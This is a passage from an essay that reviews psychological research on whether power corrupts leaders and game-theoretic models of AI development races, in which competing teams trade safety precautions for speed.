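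### Leaders who could take more

Taking money from others is a more serious form of corruption than withholding help. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested whether power makes people do it. They used versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the others, the followers, must accept the result. Deciders had more power when they had more followers or more options to choose from.

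In the first experiment, 162 of 478 students from a Swiss business school were randomly made leaders. Each leader made one anonymous choice while their followers sat in the same room. Leaders could keep a default division of money, give up a little so that followers gained more, or take extra for themselves. For every 5 points a leader took, the followers together lost 6. Some leaders could also take three times as much.

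| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| **One follower** | 39% chose selfishly | 59% |
| **Three followers** | 61% | 78% |

These are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. They show the share of leaders expected to take extra money in each condition.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default division, 16% the more generous one, and 3% the selfish one. The researchers announced these results and then had 168 leaders make five decisions in each of three stages. At first, every leader had one follower. The default gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70, and the selfish choice gave the leader 150 and the follower 10. In the second stage, a random group of 72 leaders got two more followers. In the third, they also got a more extreme option, which gave the leader 250 points and each follower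 10.

Many leaders did what they had said a responsible leader should not do. Among those who had rejected the selfish choice beforehand, 47% of the leaders whose power stayed the same never made it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power. The leaders whose power stayed the same behaved about the same throughout, while those who gained power became more selfish as their power grew. Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty took less at the beginning, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power.

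They explain the result with a simple formula. Suppose a leader takes an amount *x*, and people think that taking up to *n* is acceptable. The leader's satisfaction is

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c* × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

where *L* is the leader's starting money, *l* is how much the leader gains from each unit taken, and *c* is the discomfort of going one unit beyond what people accept. The last term is zero for a leader who stays within the norm. Beyond it, the leader keeps taking only if *l* is larger than *c*. If *l* is 1 and *c* is 1.2, the leader stops at the norm. If power lowers *c* to 0.8, the same leader takes as much as the rules allow. Bendahan and colleagues assume that power does lower *c*, because other research suggests that powerful people pay less attention to norms and to the people they affect.

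The experiment doesn't establish this, because the choices changed along with the power. With one follower, a selfish leader cost that person 60 points. With three followers, the loss was split into 20 points each, so the same choice looked less cruel. The extra option also tripled what a leader could gain. Under these conditions, a leader might take more even if his conscience hadn't changed. The result is therefore weaker evidence about character, but it may be no weaker as a forecast, because real power has the same features. A ruler who diverts public money also spreads the loss over millions of people, and can take far more than a clerk who steals from the till.

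### Which people change most

Bendahan and colleagues found that power had its strongest effect on leaders with high testosterone, a hormone that other studies link to dominance and sensitivity to rewards. Gaining power affected leaders whose testosterone was well above average more than twice as much as those well below it, though it affected both groups. Mead et al. (2018) found that power increased the exploitative, entitled part of narcissism in people with high testosterone, and suggested that a sense of entitlement might be what leads people with power to misuse it. If so, rulers would find it hard to notice their own corruption, because they would feel entitled to the larger share they take.

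Moral commitment might change the effect too. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), studied moral identity, meaning how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In both a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful went with more selfish behaviour in people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behaviour in people with a strong one. They also found that feeling powerful made the second group more alert to the moral side of a situation and the first group less alert to it, which probably explains the difference.

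This is some of the best evidence for the trust claim, because it suggests that power could make the right person better. But it fits badly with Bendahan and colleagues' finding that honest leaders became more selfish too. The two teams measured different traits, and a person can care about being moral without being especially honest, or the reverse. DeCelles and colleagues also studied people who felt powerful, while Bendahan's leaders had real control over other people's money. With only 168 leaders, Bendahan and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate protective effect of honesty. Still, the two sets of findings conflict on which trait protects people from being corrupted by power, which anyone hoping to choose a safe controller would want to know.

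Culture may also affect whether power corrupts. Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) ran four studies with 447 people in total, covering attitudes to corruption, the abuse of discretion and bribe-taking, and compared samples from Britain and China. Power was associated with more corruption among individualists, who put personal goals first, and less among collectivists, who give more weight to the group and its obligations. The samples were small, at about 112 people per study. A national average is also weak evidence about one unusual person, and loyalty to a group may do nothing for people outside it, so the findings don't show that a Chinese controller would be safer than an American one. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between Eastern and Western samples in how power affected helping.

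A lack of power can also make people behave badly. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* argues that people with less power tell more lies to make themselves look good. Someone struggling for a position has more reason to exaggerate than someone who is secure. This supports the idea that giving people security would remove one cause of dishonesty, although the paper concerns people trying to impress others, not people deciding others' fate.

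### Are rich people less kind?

Wealth is a separate question, because someone can be rich without having authority over anybody. For some years the best-known findings were those of the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues, who reported in 2012 that people of higher social class were more likely to break traffic laws, lie and cheat. *On power and its corrupting effects* (Tobore, 2023), a review of the case against power, repeats these findings and adds that drivers of more expensive cars yield less often to pedestrians. The review takes some weak results at face value. For example, it reports that standing in a powerful pose raises testosterone and tolerance for risk, but a larger experiment published in 2015 found no effect on either.

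A 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* found that better-off people are slightly more generous and helpful than others, in both Western and non-Western countries. According to PsyPost's *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis*, the correlation was 0.079 for behaviour that took time or resources and 0.039 for good intentions. A correlation of 0.079 means that class accounts for about 0.6% of the differences between people in this behaviour. The correlation was higher for public behaviour (0.065) than for private behaviour (0.016), the same pattern as in the experiments on power.

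The meta-analysis is better evidence than a few individual studies, but it does not show that Piff and colleagues were wrong about cheating. Someone could give more to charity than their neighbours and also cheat more on their taxes. Most of the pooled studies are correlational, so they can't show whether money makes people generous. They also compare ordinary people with somewhat richer ones, not with trillionaires. Overall, moderate wealth doesn't seem to make people noticeably worse, or much better when nobody sees what they do.

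### Dominant people at the top

If power sometimes improves people and sometimes makes them worse, the bad reputation of the powerful may come largely from the kind of people who reach the top. *Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) examined this selection effect in five studies with 1,366 people. Kim and Guinote measured dominance, the tendency to be forceful and push for advantage, with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way". They also measured prestige, how far people felt others respected and admired them.

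In the first study, students threw a die twice in private and received a raffle ticket for each point they reported. Nobody could tell who had lied, but more dominant students reported higher scores. In the second, 179 employees threw a virtual die five times and needed a total of 14 to qualify for a well-paid extra task. Kim and Guinote had programmed the die to give everyone a total of 12, so all 63 people who claimed 14 or more were lying.

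Two further studies assigned power at random, at least a week after measuring dominance. In one, students became either the manager of an imaginary art gallery or an assistant whose reward depended on the manager's evaluation. In the other, working adults wrote about having power or being under someone else's power, then reported how many of six puzzles they had solved, although only three were solvable. The last study asked 664 members of local Facebook groups whether they had broken Covid-19 lockdown rules. The table shows how strongly dominance and power were each associated with dishonest or rule-breaking attitudes and behaviour.

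| Participants | Measure | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 students | Reported die throws | 0.26 | Not measured |
| 179 employees | False claims about die throws | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 141 students | Excuses for cutting corners | 0.22 | −0.15 |
| 178 working adults | False claims about puzzles | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 664 Facebook group members | Breaking lockdown rules | 0.14 | 0.09 |

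Dominance predicted dishonesty every time, but it accounted for only 2% to 7% of the differences between people. Power correlated significantly with dishonesty only in the two studies where people held their power in real life, and those with power at work were more dominant than those without it. When Kim and Guinote assigned power at random, it did not make people significantly more dishonest. The gallery managers were, if anything, less inclined to excuse cutting corners. Kim and Guinote suggest that the role may have given the managers a sense of responsibility, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes a controller would take a public mission seriously.

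Kim and Guinote conclude that selection, more than power itself, may explain why powerful people seem dishonest. Their field data support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. Accounting for dominance and prestige reduced the estimated effect of power from 0.36 to 0.30 among the employees and from 0.12 to 0.10 in the lockdown study. Neither effect was still statistically significant, but each had shrunk by only about a sixth. The studies were too small to show whether the remaining link between power and dishonesty was real.

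The studies also don't rule out that power changed people. In the two field studies, people described their dominance when they already had their jobs, and years of giving orders might have made them more dominant. In the lockdown study, dominant people who supervised others broke more rules, but dominant people without power at work did not. This may mean that the two causes work together, although the difference between the groups just missed statistical significance. If the pattern is real, power would be bringing out an existing tendency, which fits Sabey's comparison with caffeine.

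People can gain power without being dominant. Those with power also scored higher on prestige, which did not predict dishonesty in any of the five studies. Kim and Guinote expect the link between power and misconduct to be strongest where people compete for positions and weaker where positions rotate. An AI company might choose its leader because the researchers respect that person's judgment, and then the selection effect could be mild. But a race between companies may reward people who take risks, whatever their colleagues' original reasons for following them.

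### What a short experiment can show about permanent rule

Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power* (2015), criticised research on power for neglecting real power with real consequences. Participants who are asked to remember being in charge don't gain any power, and they may guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. Antonakis also helped to design the games with Swiss students, partly to avoid these problems. The leaders in those games controlled real money, and in the second experiment they earned about $59 on average, which Bendahan and colleagues call substantial for research of this kind. But each ordinary selfish choice earned the leader only an extra dollar and cost the followers $1.20 between them. Bendahan and colleagues argue that corrupt behaviour in earlier studies, where the stakes were imaginary or low, suggests that power has strong effects. One could equally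 argue that a student who takes a dollar from an anonymous classmate might never take food from someone who was starving.

Because such experiments assign power at random, they can show that an ordinary person who did not fight for power may start to behave differently within minutes of getting it. This counts against the view that selection explains everything. But no ethical experiment could show what thirty years of being obeyed does to someone. Hereditary monarchy gives slightly better evidence about long-term effects, since rulers usually gained power through birth rather than ambition. However, princes grew up expecting to rule, were flattered from childhood and often had rivals to fear, so their behaviour doesn't isolate the effect of power.

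The dictator game partly resembles secure power because the leaders had no rivals, their followers could not punish them, and nobody knew who they were. Seth Herd's claim that secure power differs from any power people have held before can therefore be tested to some extent. Leaders in the game still took more as their power grew, so safety alone did not make them generous.

They were not rich, however, and abundance matters as much as safety in Herd's argument. Bendahan and colleagues think power reduces *c*, the formula's term for the discomfort of breaking a norm. Enormous wealth would also reduce *l*, because one more dollar means little to somebody who has everything. A secure and very rich ruler would feel less of this discomfort and have less to gain, and would exploit people only if *l* stayed above *c*. No experiment has measured which falls faster. For a ruler who wants status or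 revenge, *l* might not fall at all.

The research partly supports both sides. The dictator games, the weak generosity of powerful people in private, and the entitlement that Mead et al. found are reasons to fear power. The research on moral identity, the gallery managers, and the near-zero overall result for helping are reasons to trust a good controller. The evidence so far makes it unlikely that power reliably corrupts everyone who gains it, and equally unlikely that good character reliably protects them. A public that had to accept one permanent controller would need much better odds that the controller would remain good.

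### The people who would seize control

All of this concerns fairly ordinary people, and an ordinary person is unlikely to end up ruling the world. Tom Davidson of Forethought makes this point about takeovers by a person or an AI, arguing that what matters is the character of the people who would actually seize control. People vary so much in how moral they are that most of those who would do it might differ greatly from the average.

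People who are willing to seize power could be much less kind than the average person. Suppose that psychologists could score kindness so that the average person got 0 and about two thirds of people scored between −1 and 1. If only people who scored below −2 were willing to seize power, their average score would be about −2.4, and we could learn almost nothing about them from evidence that most people are decent.

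Davidson uses a similar picture but objects that whether someone seizes power depends less on their final goals than on their respect for cooperation, property, law and other people's freedom. "All consequentialists want to take over!" he writes, meaning people who judge actions only by their results. Someone might seize the world for excellent reasons, such as believing that they could end poverty by doing so. A seizure is therefore strong evidence that a person has few scruples, and weaker evidence that they want bad things. This is only slightly reassuring, because a ruler with good goals and few scruples has already overridden everyone else once out of certainty that they were right, and would probably be willing to do it again.

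How strongly the pursuit of power selects for ruthless people depends on how they gain it. Someone who stages a coup has to break the law, deceive colleagues and perhaps have people killed. The head of a company that builds the first superintelligence might only need to run the company well and be lucky. Davidson's argument applies fully to the coup leader but only partly to the company head, though it applies more to the company head if he then refuses to give up power.

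Selection could make malevolent people more common among winners than among candidates. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates for control are malevolent, and each of them is five times as likely to win as each of the others. The chance that the winner is malevolent is then (10 × 5) / (10 × 5 + 990), or about 5%, compared with 1% if all candidates were equally likely to win. In general, if a fraction *p* of candidates is malevolent and each is *r* times as likely to win as each of the others, the chance is *pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

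| Malevolent candidates | Twice as likely to win | 5 times | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 21% | 51% | 84% |

Nobody knows what share of candidates are malevolent or how malevolence affects their chances of winning. Kim and Guinote found that dominant people are overrepresented among managers, but dominance is much more common than malevolence and much less alarming. Malevolent people could be less likely to win, because building advanced AI requires hundreds of skilled employees who can leave, and a cruel or dishonest boss may lose them. If malevolent people made up 1% of candidates and were half as likely to win as the others, the winner would be malevolent about 0.5% of the time.

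However, gaining control usually takes several steps, and the advantages at each step multiply, so a bias too slight to notice in a single promotion could have a large effect overall. A person might have to become a founder, push out rivals within the company, beat other companies and then escape government control. If malevolent candidates were twice as likely as others to succeed at each of these four steps, they would be 16 times as likely to succeed at all of them. If they made up 1% of candidates at the start, they would make up about 14% of the winners.

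Herd's estimate of a 1 to 10% chance that a horrible person gains control looks reasonable in this light, but its upper end is not especially cautious. If 1% of candidates are malevolent, they need to be only 11 times as likely to win as other candidates for the chance of a malevolent winner to reach 10%. At the 5% chance used in the main example, gambling on a single ruler is worthwhile only if the future under a malevolent ruler would be less than about 20 times as bad as the future under a good ruler would be good.

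Malevolent people can have this advantage without any special talent for winning. Suppose that all 10 malevolent candidates try to gain control, but only 198 of the other 990 do, because the rest think that nobody should have so much power. If everyone who enters has an equal chance, the winner will be malevolent 10 times out of 208, again about 5%, only because most of the others stay out. A well-meaning person who understands this has a reason to enter, as Altman did in 2015 when he wanted someone other than Google to build AI first.

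## Why would well-meaning developers race for a single prize?

Once several teams have entered the race, each has to decide how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of this decision, which many later models extend. Every team in the model most wants to succeed itself, but never prefers a catastrophe to a rival's success. Even so, the teams may end up taking enormous risks.

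### One choice between speed and safety

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ that represents its talent, money and computing power. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

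A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.6 scores 0.2 and loses to a weaker team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.3. The weaker team's AI then has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 40% for the stronger team's. When μ is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins, because teams differ so much in capability.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals, so at full enmity (*e* = 1) it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

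Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning.

Now suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it, and letting a rival win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of catastrophe for nothing. The expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal:

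*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ/(*en*) is more than 1, teams take complete precautions. Otherwise, the risk of catastrophe is 1 − μ/(*en*). With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50%.

The teams gain nothing by taking this risk. They have all cut safety by the same amount, so the most capable team wins, as it would if they had all taken complete precautions. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, instead of the 0.5 it would have been with those precautions. But this is a Nash equilibrium, so a team that became more careful alone would be worse off.

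If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, the risk falls from 50% to zero. A team now gains half as much by overtaking its rival, but it loses as much as before if its own AI goes wrong.

### Knowing who is ahead

Teams usually know something about their own strength. If each knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses

*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1)

or complete precautions if this is more than 1. Stronger teams are more careful. Yet with two teams and full enmity, *s* is only *x*/2, so even the strongest possible team chooses 0.5, the level that everyone chose when they knew nothing. All other teams are less careful than that. The winner's capability is 2/3 on average, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%. A team that knows it is weak will seldom win, so it has little to lose by being reckless. Stronger teams then have to cut their own safety to stay ahead.

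If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, but to do so it must make overtaking not worthwhile for the second team. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would equal that level. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will hold back if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, so the leader's safety level can be at most Δ/*e*.

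With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for instance, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The second team could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because it already expects a value of 0.2 from the leader's possible success. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so at full enmity the risk is again 67%.

The table gives the risk of catastrophe when μ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

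| Teams | Enmity | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 40% | 22% |

Halving enmity helps less when teams know only their own strength than when they also know their rivals', because weak teams still have little to lose. When teams know each other's strength, halving enmity lets the leader take twice as much care with the same lead, and in a quarter of two-team races the lead is then big enough for complete precautions.

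Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When teams know nothing, a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with more rivals is less likely to win without the cut, so it has less to lose by making it. When everyone knows everything, adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two. The average lead falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five.

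Adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

In all these cases the teams are safest when they know nothing, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. AI companies now publish test scores with each new model, so today's race looks more like the version where every team knows everything, although the scores don't cover what a company has yet to release.

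### Enmity and trust

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They do not discuss what enmity would mean for a team that cares only about the public, but one can infer an answer from their model.

Suppose such a team is sure that it would use superintelligence well. It thinks its rival would abuse the power with probability *q*, which would be as bad as a catastrophe, and would otherwise do as much good as the team itself. The team then values the rival's success at 1 − *q*, so its enmity is *q*. If two teams each think the other has a 50% chance of becoming a tyrant, and each knows how capable the other is, they will accept a 42% risk of catastrophe.

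A more modest team would admit that it might abuse the power too, with probability *r*. Its own success is then worth only 1 − *r*, and its enmity is

*e* = 1 − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*)

A benevolent team races only if it thinks it is more trustworthy than its rivals. If it thinks it has a 10% chance of going bad and its rival has a 50% chance, its enmity is about 0.44. Its enmity is zero if it thinks both have a 50% chance, although it might then wonder whether anyone should build the AI.

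Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) write in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the United States went ahead with the atomic bomb despite scientists' safety concerns partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. They presume that it would have accepted less risk if its competitor had been Britain. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

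The size of the prize matters as well as the identity of the rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a country is unlikely to take great risks to beat even a bitter enemy to the next fighter jet, because coming second would not hurt it much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that otherwise responsible people could cut corners if they feared a rival might turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage.

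If every team trusted any winner to serve everyone, enmity would be zero, and so would the risk. The table suggests that near-zero enmity is almost as good when teams know no team's capability or every team's. But when teams know only their own, the formula for two teams and μ = 1 gives a risk of about 33% however small enmity becomes, unless it is exactly zero. A team with almost no chance of winning loses almost nothing by being reckless, so even slight enmity tempts it, and more capable teams take more risks in response. This result depends on the highest score always winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, luck also affects who wins, so even a weak team has something to lose, and all teams approach complete precautions as enmity disappears.

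A trusting leader isn't enough to make the race safe. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the argument about overtaking depends only on the second team's. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and would be happy for anyone to succeed, while the second team has an enmity of 1. The leader still chooses a safety level of only 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.2, which would be more dangerous for everyone. The leader would do better to withdraw openly, because a team with no rivals left has no reason to skimp on safety. The model doesn't allow this, since all teams choose at the same time. A real leader could withdraw, but it would have to trust the other team with the prize.

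### When a small lead might not win

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Research is less predictable than that, so Emery-Xu and colleagues add a number *m* for how decisive a lead is. If two teams have scores *a* and *b*, the first wins with probability

exp(*ma*) / (exp(*ma*) + exp(*mb*))

where exp(*z*) is about 2.718 raised to the power *z*. If *m* is 0, the winner is a matter of pure luck. With a lead of 0.1 in its score, a team wins 62% of the time if *m* is 5, 73% if *m* is 10, and 99% if *m* is 50.

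Races are generally more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck has less effect on who wins. When the outcome depends almost entirely on luck, cutting safety hardly improves a team's chances, so few teams do it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the atomic bomb race became more decisive as the science became clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 there was much less uncertainty. The United States spent heavily on the project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

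Whether it is safer for teams to know one another's strength also depends on how decisive the race is. Teams that learn this may find that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In an example with high enmity (*e* = 0.9 and μ = 1.44), Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the decisiveness *m* is above about 6. At that level, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer. Even in an extremely decisive race, the difference can be small. With the same enmity and μ, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk at 49% whether knowledge is public or private. Openness is therefore less generally dangerous than it first appeared, although Emery-Xu and colleagues agree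 that complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge.

Secrecy can also make a team wrongly believe that it is behind. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the Americans would give up the race. Because he didn't back up the boast, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States raced to catch up. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40, but by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. The false belief sped up the race, but this is weaker evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

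Nobody has measured *m* for AI, and teams act on what they believe about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous by persuading people that every small lead counts. Their example, the excitement about large language models, has not held up, but the warning still applies whenever people exaggerate the value of a few months' lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also change the model so that the loser can cause a catastrophe, which increases the predicted risk. In the original, only the winner can cause one, but AI companies train, test and release powerful systems throughout the race. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, a team benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. With two ignorant teams, μ = 1 and a fully decisive race, the revised formula gives a risk of 75% instead of 50% at full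 enmity, and 25% instead of zero at an enmity of 0.5.

### A distant prize

In the models so far, teams earn nothing until somebody wins. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) lets developers earn money along the way. Two developers race through *W* rounds. In each round they share a benefit *b* from products they already sell, and whoever finishes first gets a much larger prize *B*. Safe development costs more. Unsafe development is faster by a factor *v*, but an unsafe developer has a probability *p* of losing everything in a disaster, and might be caught and earn nothing that round.

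These developers tend to copy whichever developers are doing well rather than work out the best strategy, so successful behaviour spreads through the population. Some always act safely, some always act unsafely, and others start out safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Good intentions don't affect the result, because few others copy a careful developer who keeps losing.

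Whether unsafe behaviour spreads depends heavily on how far away the prize is. In Han and colleagues' main example, the ordinary income *b* is 4 per round and the prize *B* is 10,000. If the race takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, and speed matters more than almost anything else. If it takes a million rounds, the prize is worth 0.01 per round, so the ordinary income matters more. Safe developers then do better unless the risks of disaster and of being caught are both low.

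When the prize is close, two thresholds matter. If everyone is unsafe, they all finish *v* times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. They are better off all being safe if (1 − *p*)*v* is less than 1, which means that *p* is more than 1 − 1/*v*. But Han and colleagues find that safe behaviour is likely to spread only if *p* is more than 1 − 1/(3*v*), because an unsafe developer also takes the whole prize whenever it meets a safe one. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

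| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | What spreads | What is best for developers as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development | Safe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

The problem that Armstrong and colleagues described, where each developer acts in its own interest and all end up worse off, arises only in the middle range. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should discourage unsafe development there but could do harm by discouraging it when the risk is lower. They even find that regulators should encourage more risk-taking under some conditions when the prize is distant. However, more competitors widen the middle range, and in a short race the range where safe development prevails without regulation disappears.

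This is a useful correction to the idea that every race ends in recklessness, but it gives little comfort about superintelligence. Han and colleagues define welfare as the average benefit to the developers. In the basic model, an unsafe developer loses its winnings if there is a disaster. In an extension, the other racers share the damage, but neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race. A 30% risk may be worth taking when the most a company can lose is its investment, but if everybody could die, the calculation leaves out the hazard externality, which is nearly all the harm.

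### If catastrophe is worse than losing

Armstrong and colleagues limit enmity to 1, so a team considers a rival's victory at most as bad as a catastrophe. At full enmity, a team that expects to lose would be no worse off in a catastrophe. Full enmity may exaggerate how reckless real people would be, because an executive who hated the thought of a rival winning would probably still prefer that to dying.

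Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a catastrophe that does more harm than the prize is worth. In their model, two states each choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make the technology safe. If both think a catastrophe would be bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest whatever the other does. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, they can reach a situation called "Trust", in which each would pause if it were sure the other would too. In another, less favorable case, the leader pauses and the state behind it races to catch up.

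In the earlier table of two firms, the prize was worth 10 and a catastrophe counted as zero, the same as losing. If each firm instead counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 15, it would do better by being careful whatever its rival did. The firms would only need to fear a catastrophe more, without becoming more generous or trusting each other.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe would be. Every player's payoff includes the same catastrophe term, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. But it cancels out only if waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely, and in Roussel and colleagues' model waiting does make it less likely. An executive who thinks rivals would release something equally dangerous next month will see little point in stopping, even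 if they are terrified, while one who thinks stopping would reduce the danger has a selfish reason to stop.

### Later choices, and sharing the prize

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't revise it. Real developers can slow down when they see a warning sign, speed up when a rival gains on them, or match a competitor's restraint. Newer models, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), let firms choose their speed at every moment, and Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had volunteers make repeated choices. The one-off model is most realistic if the decisive period is too short for anyone to respond.

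It also leaves out what the winner does with the prize, except through the fixed number *e*. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine a proposal for firms to promise in advance that they would give away much of any enormous profits from AI. If the losers also value the causes that receive the money, coming second is less of a loss. Suppose the winner gives away a share τ, and all firms think that spending on these causes is a fraction *d* as bad as a catastrophe. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

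*e* × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

When two firms know each other's strength, with μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk is 67%. If each promises half the prize to causes it likes fairly well (*d* = 0.2), effective enmity falls to 0.56 and the risk falls to 45%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36, even after allowing for the money the winner gives away. A purely selfish firm would therefore want to sign if its rival signed too. Bova and colleagues suggest making the promise binding only once every competitor has joined, and find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous.

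Such a pledge could do more for safety than a founder's private decision to be generous, because it changes what rivals expect. But rivals must believe the pledge, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings to enforce it. They also assume that the winner can divide the prize, which is easier with profits than with control over a superintelligence.

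## When would self-interested firms slow down instead?

Even an AI company that cares only about profit might choose pacing, because it can adjust its speed as it watches its rivals. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI capability research so that safety work can catch up. The market already rewards some caution about everyday harms such as toxic answers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competing businesses that build on an AI model generally spend more on its safety than would maximise their industry's profits, although the company supplying the model may spend too little. The paper does not cover catastrophes, which would hurt careful and careless companies alike.

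### Waiting for safety to catch up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance its capability, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

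Pacing in this model means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold. Some invented numbers show what a firm gives up by doing so. Suppose that safety advances half as fast as a firm can race, and that a firm's profits grow at these yearly rates:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 10% | −10% |
| **Firm races** | 40% | 20% |

Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same no matter how far the leading firm is above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year instead of 10%. When the risk is below 10% a year, the extra growth is worth more to them than the lost safety, so both prefer to race. An agreement to pace would collapse, because a firm that broke it would face the same risk as in a joint race but earn more.

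When the risk is above 10%, both firms are better off if both pace, and they can sustain this. Each holds back because it expects that if it sprinted, the other would too, and its 40% growth would not last. But the firms can also get stuck racing. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing down would only make the firm fall behind, and the danger would return as soon as the rival crossed the threshold.

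When the risk from racing is above 30%, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. If a firm is at the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down, it can keep both firms safe by pacing until the rival catches up. Its profits then shrink by 10% a year instead of growing by 20%, but the 30 percentage points of growth it gives up are smaller than the risk it avoids.

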